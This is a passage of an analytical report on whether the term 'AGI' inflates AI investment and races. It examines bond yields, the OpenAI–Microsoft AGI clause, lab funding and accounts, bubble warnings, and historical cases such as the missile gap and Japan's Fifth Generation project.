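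Chow and colleagues first made the argument when long-term real rates were low. They concluded that either investors didn't expect transformative AI for decades, or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. By March 31, 2026, when Halperin gave his interview, the American 30-year real rate had reached 2.75%. He said this was the highest in 20 to 25 years but far below what it would be if investors shared the expectations common in San Francisco.

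That is good evidence that most investors are not confident of explosive growth, but much weaker evidence against a small chance of it. If there is a 5% chance that AI will make a payment due in 30 years worthless to investors, because by then they will be either extremely rich or dead, a bond that promises this payment loses 5% of its price. Spread over 30 years, that loss raises the yield by less than 0.2 percentage points, which would be easy to miss among the other things that move bond yields. A 50% chance would raise it by about 2.4 points.

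A 5% chance of AGI can thus account for most of an AI company's share price while hardly affecting interest rates, so high share prices and moderate interest rates don't have to contradict each other. Halperin himself says that expectations of 5% economic growth would be hard to detect in interest rates, let alone a small chance of faster growth.

### Bond yields around new models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) uses an event study of bonds to look for smaller changes in expectations. It covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these releases, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Chow and colleagues' theory suggests the opposite, that good news about AI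 should raise yields. The fall usually began two or three weeks before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had already seen the model.

Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. They then corrected for having tested many kinds of bond. When they counted 15 trading days on either side of each release, a result as extreme as the real one would occur by chance about 4% of the time. When they counted 30 days on either side, it would occur by chance 13% of the time.

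They then divided the releases using Metaculus, a forecasting site where people predict when a "general" AI system will pass a demanding set of tests. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the predicted date moved closer, but showed no clear change around the 13 where it moved further away. This pattern is harder to dismiss as luck, though dropping certain combinations of two or three release dates makes it statistically insignificant. One of the release dates, March 14, 2023, came four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which moved bonds for reasons unrelated to AI.

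Bond investors therefore seem to respond to news about how soon something like AGI will arrive, even though the bonds have no direct connection to AI. However, they were responding to new models, not to a change in terminology.

Nvidia's share price mostly moved no more around these releases than around random dates. If hopes of AGI made up most of that price, news that AGI was closer should have raised it noticeably. In the invented example, raising the chance of AGI from 2% to 3% makes the company worth 25% more. But investors may have expected the releases, and Nvidia, as a chip supplier, is an imperfect substitute for OpenAI or Anthropic, which were private throughout the period.

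### Why good news might lower yields

The simplest reading of Andrews and Farboodi's result is that each release led investors to lower their forecast of annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or to see less chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction. If the cause was lower growth forecasts, 30 releases would have cut expected annual growth by about 1.5 points, which is hard to believe. Several economists have offered other explanations.

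AGI could lower interest rates if people expected it to make shareholders rich while wages suffered. People who own few shares and fear for their wages would save more in safe bonds, which would lower yields. In Caleb Maresca's model of this effect, growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces his summary. If Maresca is right, interest rates could be low even if investors confidently expected AGI.

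*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) might support this explanation. It found that yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of open models, which anyone can download. Closed models may concentrate the gains from AI among fewer owners than open models do. Investors may therefore care about who will profit from AI as well as how capable it becomes.

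*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) argues instead that falling yields may reflect optimism. If AI makes the economy grow faster, the government will collect more tax and repay its debts more easily, so investors will accept a lower return on its bonds. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this in the price of insurance against an American default, which mostly did not change around the time of the releases.

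### The rise in yields during 2026

Real yields kept climbing in 2026, as Chow and colleagues' theory predicts if investors increasingly expect AI to transform the economy. Robertson (2026) reports in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that the American 30-year real yield reached about 3% in August, close to an 18-year high. The 10-year real yield was 2.91% on December 2, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

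Some strategists credit AI with part of the rise in yields. Reuters' *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (2026) quotes JPMorgan Private Bank's Jacob Manoukian, who thinks bond investors may be anticipating higher productivity. In October, the Dutch bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, and about 70% of that fifth to hopes of higher productivity, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). On that estimate, such hopes explain about 14% of the rise. ING attributed most of the rest to inflation and government deficits.

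AI can also raise yields through borrowing. The investors and analysts whom Robertson cites name heavy borrowing by large technology companies, alongside government borrowing, as a leading cause of the rise. The companies' borrowing would push yields up even if everyone who bought the bonds thought AGI was nonsense.

Two falls in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 gave conflicting evidence about how much AI affects bond yields. In October, yields fell sharply as AI shares sold off. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, notes that the 10-year yield fell by 0.09 percentage points on October 15 despite two worse-than-expected inflation reports. In early November, AI shares fell again as investors worried about tighter rules for data centres, but yields hardly moved. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, concludes that high yields are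 caused by deficits rather than AI.

Neither episode is a clean test. Frightened investors buy government bonds when shares of any kind fall, and MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) describes such panic buying in October. This buying would lower yields even if nobody had changed their mind about long-term growth. In November, fear that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates pushed yields up, which could have hidden a fall caused by AI.

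According to ING, the 10-year real yield reached 4% during the dot-com boom, more than a percentage point above its level in December 2026. Investors then were excited about the internet, not AGI, so a belief in AGI isn't needed to explain today's yields.

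## Company accounts, funding rounds and contracts

A share price reflects both what a company earns now and what investors hope it will earn later. Accounts and contracts make the two easier to separate. Accounts record what customers have paid, and a contract can make a payment depend explicitly on AGI, as the one between OpenAI and Microsoft did for nearly seven years.

### The AGI clause

In 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit, set up a for-profit arm to pay for computing power, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. In the announcement, quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI said it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI insisted on this condition, according to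 The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*.

Microsoft's early investment in OpenAI is weak evidence that AGI talk inflates investment. Microsoft had put in more than $13 billion by October 2025, much of it on terms that would have ended its access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. It was also entitled to a capped share of the profits, so it could still have gained from AGI, but it was paying largely for whatever OpenAI could build before then.

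A court would find it hard to apply the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Willison quotes a December 2024 report in The Information about an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under it, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This protected the investors well, since OpenAI could not leave the arrangement until its technology could pay them in full. The definition leaves out intelligence, and it is less precise than it looks because people could argue for years about whether a system is "able" to earn money it hasn't earned yet.

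Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI too early, and that this power may have given OpenAI leverage in negotiations.

That month the companies revised the agreement. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, worth roughly $135 billion. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.

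So the label still affected how much OpenAI owed Microsoft. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI took in $50 billion a year and owed Microsoft a fifth of it. If the panel had declared that OpenAI had reached AGI, the company would have saved $10 billion a year, even if its systems were no different from the day before.

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon. The same day, Microsoft published a joint statement with OpenAI confirming that the October terms still held and that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed. The definition lasted two more months, until April 27, when OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

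| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Selling access to models for use in other software | Only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI | On any cloud |

Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm of independent analysts, both conclude that the AGI clause is dead. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has published the full contract, but the new wording is hard to read any other way.

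OpenAI said it wanted a simpler and more predictable agreement. Its deal with Amazon was probably also a factor. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion, OpenAI planned to use Amazon's chips, and Directions on Microsoft recalls that Microsoft had hinted it might dispute the deal. The AGI clause seems to have ended because of a quarrel over who could sell OpenAI's models, rather than because of any new view about AGI.

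OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" in September 2026, just over four months after the clause ended. Under the October terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel and could have ended both the payments and Microsoft's exclusive rights, so he would have had to choose his words carefully. By September, he could talk about AGI without that risk.

The clause shows that the AGI label could have legal and financial consequences. But it determined how two companies divided money, which is different from drawing more money into AI. Both kept investing after the clause ended. Each time they had to make AGI precise enough to base payments on, they chose a criterion further removed from the technology: first a profit figure, then a panel's decision, and finally a date.

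One of the October changes may have added to the race by allowing Microsoft to pursue AGI independently. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) describes the company as free to compete directly with OpenAI by June. An extra competitor tends to raise total spending, as in the simple contest model.

### Raising money with and without the word

Young companies with no sales are a good place to look for the AGI label's effect on investment, because investors have little to value except the plan and the people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and planned to sell nothing before building a safe superintelligence. By September the company had raised $1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion.

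Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects the term "AGI" because he thinks human intelligence is itself specialised. His company takes its name from the phrase he prefers, "advanced machine intelligence". In March 2026 it raised about $1 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money.

In these first rounds, investors paid nearly the same to back a founder who promises superintelligence as to back LeCun, who dislikes such terms. This suggests that they were paying for a famous scientist. In April 2025, however, Safe Superintelligence raised another $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation, a sixfold rise in seven months that sales can't explain. Two companies are too few to settle much, especially when they raised money at different stages of the boom. LeCun also promised machines that understand the physical world, so his pitch differed more in vocabulary than in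 ambition.

At least one fund is openly based on an AGI forecast. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays predicted AGI by about 2027, named his hedge fund Situational Awareness after them. It had more than $1.5 billion by the summer of 2025 and reportedly gained 47% in the first half of that year. The forecast attracted money, but the gains don't confirm the forecast, because the fund invested in suppliers of chips and electricity, whose shares rise when companies build data centres for any reason. The fund is also tiny compared with the industry's spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on equipment and buildings in the third quarter of 2026, or more than $2 billion a day.

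The very large investments have gone to companies with large sales. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion. Its revenue that quarter was $11.6 billion, so investors paid a very high price, about 21 times annual sales at that rate.

Amazon, already a major investor in Anthropic, completed its $50 billion investment in OpenAI by the end of July, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. An investor might back both labs as insurance if it expected a single lab to win everything but didn't know which. It might also just want two big customers for its chips and data centres.

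On November 19, Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The shares closed at $97.17, which valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion.

Anthropic had to publish a prospectus to sell its shares, and a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can expect lawsuits. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages cover risks, including AI systems that "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". SpaceX, which went public in June, covered its risks in 38 pages.

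Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Investors therefore heard something close to both the threshold idea and the prize belief, even though Anthropic's chief executive avoids the word "AGI". Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic plays down the dangers and tries to sound like a normal company. If so, its lawyers and bankers thought it would sell more shares with a fairly ordinary pitch than with an apocalyptic one.

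### What customers pay for

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company still made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter.

That loss is a poor guide to whether the business is viable. Anthropic blamed it mainly on computing power bought under short-term deals, which costs far more than capacity under long contracts. The quarter also included $2 billion in charges for a scheme that matches employees' donations. Without these non-cash charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Most of the $23.3 billion net loss came from notes the company had issued that convert into shares. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic did, and accountants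 record that increase as a loss.

Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Hanna and Bender's description of executives who use AGI to collect billions fits the amount raised better than the amount still on hand.

Slowing growth is a more serious worry. Anthropic's revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter and by 47% in the third, but Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, argues that monthly revenue hardly rose between July and September. Zhao (赵), in *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”*, reports an estimate that it grew by 3.4% to 6.6% a month over that period, based on a preliminary revenue figure slightly below the final one. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic had a bad quarter, partly because rivals' models had improved relative to its own, but expects growth to pick up.

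Competition already costs Anthropic money. The company says price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters, when revenue rose by $5.4 billion. Zhao reports that the price of its tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for, had fallen to a record low. A company on course to take the whole market would not normally have to cut prices, though it might choose to if it thought its current market share would determine whether it succeeded.

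Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November, double the figure of a year earlier, and Xinhua put its net income at $65.3 billion. The revenue is weaker evidence of real demand than it looks, because it comes from other companies, such as cloud providers, that may be buying chips because they expect AGI rather than because they have customers waiting.

The cloud companies seem to have customers waiting. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, sums up the October results as hot demand and "monstrous" spending. In January, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expected to spend at least $640 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026. By July they expected to spend $720–745 billion, and in October $720–740 billion. Brockman announced the AGI era between the July and October forecasts, and the top of the range fell slightly. The announcement may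 still have had an effect, because shortages can hide one, and Microsoft cut its forecast because suppliers were late with capacity.

Ehsan (2026) reports in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* that the five biggest technology companies now spend more on AI than their operations earn. They have to borrow or run down their savings to cover the difference.

Some of the industry's revenue also comes from its own investors. In a circular deal, a supplier invests in a lab, and the lab promises to buy the supplier's products. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab that spends it all on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes the International Monetary Fund's review of 14 such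 deals since 2023. Companies provided about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion in future revenue. Even if the buyers spent all of that funding on the promised purchases, they would still need about $450 billion from other sources.

Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*, reports that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including the revenue share. OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6 billion at the end of that year. The revenue was well above the roughly $13 billion Microsoft had invested in OpenAI by the previous October. Much of OpenAI's money comes from users, but an outsider can't tell how much of the $24.1 billion came from them and how much came from OpenAI's investors.

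### How much growth the promises need

Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and data centres, but the period is less clear. Zhao cites a confidential draft of the prospectus in which at least $518 billion of commitments ran over ten years and about 80% were irrevocable. The calculations below assume that the $895 billion is also spread over ten years, evenly enough that the timing of payments within that period can be ignored. They start from annual revenue of $68 billion, which is four times third-quarter revenue.

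| What revenue has to cover | Growth needed each year | Revenue in the final year |
|---|---|---|
| The commitments and nothing else, over ten years | 5% | $110 billion |
| The commitments with 60% of revenue, over ten years | 14% | $250 billion |
| The commitments with 60% of revenue, over five years | 54% | $590 billion |
| A 10% yearly return on the first-day share price, over ten years | 27% | $730 billion |

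The second row is the most reasonable test of the commitments, since Anthropic also has to pay its staff and other costs. It requires 14% growth a year. Even the lowest estimate of Anthropic's recent growth, 3.4% a month, amounts to 49% a year. Microsoft, which is not thought to have built AGI, already had more than $250 billion in revenue in its 2025 financial year. So Anthropic can meet its commitments by selling more of the kinds of products it sells now, unless the payments are due much sooner than ten years or price cuts cancel out the growth.

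Shareholders need more than that. The last row assumes that in 2036 Anthropic keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit and investors value the company at 25 times that profit. Revenue would have to reach about $730 billion, roughly what Amazon took in during 2025 at a much thinner margin. That is a very optimistic forecast for a company that sold $1.4 billion in a quarter of 2025, though the revenue would be only about 2.4% of the $30 trillion market that Anthropic has described to investors. A buyer at $97 has to believe that AI will become one of the world's largest industries and that Anthropic will keep a good part of it, but doesn't have to believe in a threshold or a single winner.

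The same test is harder for the industry as a whole. If the four cloud companies spend $730 billion a year on equipment that lasts six years, and want a 10% return, each year's spending has to bring in about $168 billion a year after running costs. If running costs take 40% of revenue, that requires $280 billion in annual sales. After six years of such spending, the companies would need about $1.7 trillion in sales every year. AI would have to supply only part of that, because some of the equipment serves search, advertising and ordinary cloud customers.

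The leading labs are far from sums like these. Zhao cites the investor Brad Gerstner's view that their combined annual revenue rate must rise from about $100 billion in July to $180–200 billion by December to justify AI share prices. If the trend in Zhao's article continues, Anthropic and OpenAI would reach about $159 billion. That total slightly overstates their revenue, since Anthropic counts everything that customers pay through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

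Labs and cloud companies probably can't earn $1.7 trillion a year from assistants that make existing jobs slightly easier. AI would have to take over a lot of the work that employers now pay people to do. Of everything in the accounts, this requirement comes closest to depending on AGI. But AI could do a tenth of the world's office work without outperforming people at most office work, and twenty companies could share the revenue. Investors in data centres are betting on how far and how fast AI spreads, the question of diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor raised, rather than on which company reaches AGI first.

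### Warnings of a bubble

In August 2025 Sam Altman told reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, and in the same conversation called AI the most important thing to happen in a very long time. In October 2025 the Bank of England warned that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased.

A year later, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, warned of market shocks as the Bank drew attention to about $450 billion of AI debt issued that year, Dina (2026) reports in *‘Not everybody always wins’*. According to The Business Index's *Bank of England Boss Warns AI Markets Have Priced Every Company* (2026), he objected that markets price every AI company as a winner. Such pricing fits badly with the prize belief and looks more like ordinary overconfidence about an industry.

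The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, focuses on how companies pay for the AI boom and describes the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion in AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before, and that their debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion.

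Much of the borrowing for data centres is hard to see in technology companies' accounts. A technology company can set up a separate firm that borrows money to build a data centre, then promise to rent it for years. The technology company doesn't record the loan as its own debt, but it still has to pay the rent if the expected demand never arrives.

Vamvakidis and Wu explain how trouble could spread through the circular deals. If a lab that has received investment runs short of money, it buys less from its suppliers. The suppliers' revenue forecasts fall, their stakes in the lab lose value, and the debt behind the deals becomes riskier. This could happen whether or not anybody expected AGI. Railway investors in the nineteenth century lost fortunes even though railways worked and people kept using them.

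Those who defend the spending point to customer demand. Anthropic's sales grew twelvefold in a year, and Mowshowitz notes that its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. The Bank credits AI investment with supporting global growth. EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that Bailey said much the same about Britain in November, but warned that profits might come late or fall short.

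Investors appear to be divided too. Companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in market value in the week Anthropic went public, yet Anthropic's shares ended their first day 17% above the offer price.

A slowdown would hurt some companies much more than others. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it could survive a few years of growth at 50% instead of 150%. Blodget is more worried about firms such as CoreWeave, which rent out computing power and have borrowed tens of billions of dollars assuming that demand will keep growing extraordinarily fast. Their shares were already collapsing in October, while demand for AI was still rising.

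## Races without the term, and what followed when the term changed

If talk of AGI fuels an arms race, people should race less without it. We can't test this directly for the 2020s, but governments have raced before without the term, against rivals they misjudged. Since 2025, several of the people who made the term famous have dropped it, revived it or replaced it with another, while continuing to build much the same systems.

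### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. American intelligence agencies soon forecast that the Soviet Union could have as many as 500 such missiles by about 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

American officials feared a surprise attack, because the country kept its nuclear bombers on a fairly small number of airfields and a few hundred missiles might destroy most of the bombers before they could take off. So the missile race had its own version of the prize belief, that a temporary lead would let one side disarm the other. It had no threshold like AGI, because both countries were already building missiles and the worry was about how many each had.

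The Gaither committee, which advised President Eisenhower, recommended about $44 billion in extra spending over five years, when the whole defence budget was roughly $40 billion a year. More than half of the extra money was for fallout shelters. Eisenhower rejected most of it. He had seen photographs from U-2 spy planes that showed no large Soviet missile force. But the planes had covered only part of the Soviet Union, and he couldn't publish what they found.

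John Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and won. In February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there seemed to be no gap. Yet in March Kennedy asked Congress for more missile submarines and for twice the factory capacity for the new Minuteman missile. By September the intelligence estimate had dropped to between 10 and 25 Soviet missiles, and the real number was four. America eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen.

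Spending on an arms race can evidently continue after the belief that started it has faded. By 1961 the Air Force wanted far more missiles than it got, and the president, who had promised to close the missile gap, could hardly announce that he would build fewer. These pressures make it hard to say how much of the arsenal resulted from the mistaken belief in a gap. McNamara thought much of it did, and said in a 1967 speech that with better information about Soviet plans, America would not have needed to build so many weapons.

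By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than America did, so the rival Americans had imagined in 1960 had become real. Critics of AGI talk fear the same will happen with China. But the Soviets also had reasons to build missiles besides the number of American Minutemen, including their humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

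In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started a ten-year project to build what it called fifth-generation computers. Engineers distinguished earlier generations by their parts, from vacuum tubes to transistors to chips. The new machines were meant to use many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge, and people would talk to them in ordinary language.

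Japanese companies had recently overtaken American ones in memory chips and were selling huge numbers of cars in America, so foreign observers took the plan seriously. In 1983 the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, a popular book which warned that Japan could dominate the computer industry and called for an American response.

| Programme | Years | Approximate cost |
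|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation project (Japan) | 1982–1992 | $400 million |
| Strategic Computing Initiative (United States) | 1983–1993 | $1 billion |
| Alvey Programme (Britain) | 1983–1988 | £350 million, then about $500 million |

The two responses together cost nearly four times as much as the project that provoked them. That ratio overstates the reaction, because the American and British programmes also paid for chip design and software engineering that both countries wanted anyway. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran the American programme and had many military uses in mind, including a self-driving vehicle and a computer assistant for fighter pilots. The Japanese challenge helped DARPA win support from Congress.

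Japan's engineers built their parallel machines, and the machines worked. But ordinary computers had improved so quickly that few customers wanted special ones designed around logic. In 1992 the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone. DARPA had begun to cut its AI spending in 1987, after the programme fell well short of its most ambitious goals. The programme still produced some useful things, such as planning software that helped the armed forces move equipment during the Gulf War.

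This mistake differed from the one about missiles. American observers correctly understood Japan's goal, which Japan had announced, but misjudged whether the effort would work. Something similar could be true of AGI. China might sincerely pursue it, as some Chinese executives say they do, and an American who correctly reported this could still be wrong about what China would gain.

Both cases are strong evidence that governments will race without the term "AGI", but weaker evidence that labels don't matter. "Fifth generation" gave a whole field's next goal a single name and suggested that one country would reach it first, much as critics say "AGI" does. "Missile gap" was also a catchphrase, and Kennedy used it to good effect. People remember these two races partly because the fears behind them were so mistaken, so the cases aren't evidence of how often such fears are wrong.

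### Executives give up the word

In February 2025 Sam Altman wrote that "systems that start to point to AGI are coming into view". In March, Fortune (2025) reported that Dario Amodei thought AI of this kind could arrive as early as 2026, and that many researchers dismissed such forecasts as marketing.

By August the mood had changed, in what Fortune (2025) called a "wholesale vibe shift". Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super-useful term". Eric Schmidt, who in April had expected AGI within three to five years, urged Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. David Sacks and the AI researcher Andrew Ng both called AGI overhyped.

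The shift was smaller than it sounded. In the same week that Altman criticized the term, he called OpenAI's new GPT-5 model a "significant step on the path to AGI", according to Milmo and Kerr's August 2025 *Guardian* article, *‘It’s missing something’*. By late September he was predicting that AI would surpass human intelligence by 2030 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). That winter he said on a podcast that the industry had gone wrong by never defining AGI, and that AGI might already have "whooshed by", in the words of Windows Central.

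Other companies moved to a more ambitious term, "superintelligence". Meta had said in 2024 that it was working towards AGI. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for nearly half of Scale AI, hired Scale's head, Alexandr Wang, and named its new AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg said the next month that superintelligence was "now in sight". Microsoft set up a superintelligence team in November, shortly after its revised contract with OpenAI allowed it to pursue AGI alone. David Bader, a computer scientist whom Milmo and Kerr interviewed, said companies were rushing to claim superintelligence because of "competitive positioning" and a wish to attract talent and investment.

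Some researchers avoid "AGI" for nearly the opposite reason. They think the term has come to mean too little. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and its risks, wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence at the start of 2026 that the term "practically begs to be watered down". She proposed watching for a different milestone, a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems, together with the chips, power plants and robots they depend on, that could keep running and making more copies of themselves if every human suddenly died. Cotra thinks this might exist within five years and probably will within ten. She allows for a period in which nobody can tell whether the few remaining human workers are essential, so it may be unclear exactly when the milestone is reached. It is still a threshold, though, and a far more dramatic one than most definitions of AGI.

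### Spending and progress during the retreat

The executives' change of vocabulary can be set beside what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend.

| Date | What executives were saying | Expected spending by the four companies |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Altman finds "AGI" unhelpful, and Meta prefers "superintelligence" | Nearly $400 billion in 2025 |
| January 2026 | Altman has suggested that AGI may have passed unnoticed | At least $640 billion in 2026 |
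| July 2026 | Altman says AGI is very close | $720–745 billion in 2026 |
| October 2026 | Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang have announced that AGI is here | $720–740 billion in 2026 |

The companies planned to raise spending by about 60% in 2026, and they made those plans while "AGI" was out of fashion. The forecast barely changed after Brockman and Huang brought the word back. The 60% is approximate because the first figure in the table covers spending on AI, while the others cover all equipment and buildings. The companies had also ordered some of the 2026 equipment before the vocabulary changed. Still, if the term were sustaining investment, its decline should have had some effect on a forecast issued five months later.

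Fried noted that Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all announced new or updated models within the same week in early September 2026. One week doesn't establish a trend, but it suggests that the industry still had a reason to hurry.

The measured ability of AI models rose faster than before. METR estimates the length of software task that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025 it found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its estimate was a little over two hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and about fourteen and a half hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. At the old pace, the later figure would have been about four hours. METR warned that this figure was very uncertain because its tests contained too few long tasks, but even the bottom of its range was about six hours.

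Computing power has been growing for even longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train the leading models had grown four- to fivefold every year since 2010. For most of that time, few executives or ministers would have used the term "AGI" in public. OpenAI's 2026 training run for Astra was the company's largest yet.

This long record is strong evidence against the term "AGI" as a cause, but weaker evidence against belief in AGI as one. The founders of DeepMind, which began in 2010, and OpenAI, which began in 2015, wanted to build AGI, and both labs did much to push training runs to new sizes. A small number of people with money and an unfashionable idea could have set the pace for the rest of the industry, whatever other companies called their work.

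By Altman's own account, the belief played a large part in OpenAI's spending. He said in a 2026 podcast, reported by 龙 in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, that cloud companies, chipmakers and energy suppliers told OpenAI it was completely mad when it first asked them for so much computing power. In early 2025 the company worried that its revenue wouldn't keep up with the computing power it was buying, so it branched out into consumer apps and media, partly to use the chips. Altman now calls that plan absurd, because revenue across the industry rose far more steeply than anyone expected. If he is right, OpenAI acted on a belief before it had the customers to justify the spending, and they came later. He has an interest in telling the story that way, but it fits the sales figures of 2026 better than it fits the charge of inflated investment.

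His views about the threshold are also not very firm. In the same podcast he said AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6, OpenAI's model at the time, was near the threshold. But in another interview that July, summarised by ifeng, he described progress as a continuing exponential curve with no single tipping point, though he thought humanity had reached a decisive period in which the curve could go in very different directions.

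That inconsistency is typical of the episode and limits what it can prove. Most of the people who stopped saying "AGI" still expected a dramatic threshold, and several expected a more dramatic one. The spending figures can therefore show only what happens when executives change the label, not what would happen if they stopped believing in a threshold. The split between Biden's and Trump's officials over chip exports is still a better comparison for that question.

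### "AGI has arrived"

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that the arrival of AGI would give nobody a reason to do anything differently. Their prediction got a rough test in September 2026, when two prominent executives announced that AGI had arrived.

Their words were less definite than the headlines. At the Astra briefing on September 3, Brockman told reporters that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" and that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (quoted by Siegler from the technology site The New Stack). Asked whether Astra might mark the arrival of AGI, he said, "I think it might be about this model." Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, notes that OpenAI was not officially calling Astra AGI. Around the time of the launch, Altman dismissed AGI as an irrelevant marketing term, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*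 (2026).

Huang, the head of Nvidia, was blunter, posting "AGI has arrived" on September 6. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, replied within hours that Huang had given no evidence or definitions. He called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes and criticizes both men. Forrester thought Huang's claim sounded like marketing, but objected that Marcus had moved from a definition he helped write to a list of ten requirements, some of which look more like superintelligence.

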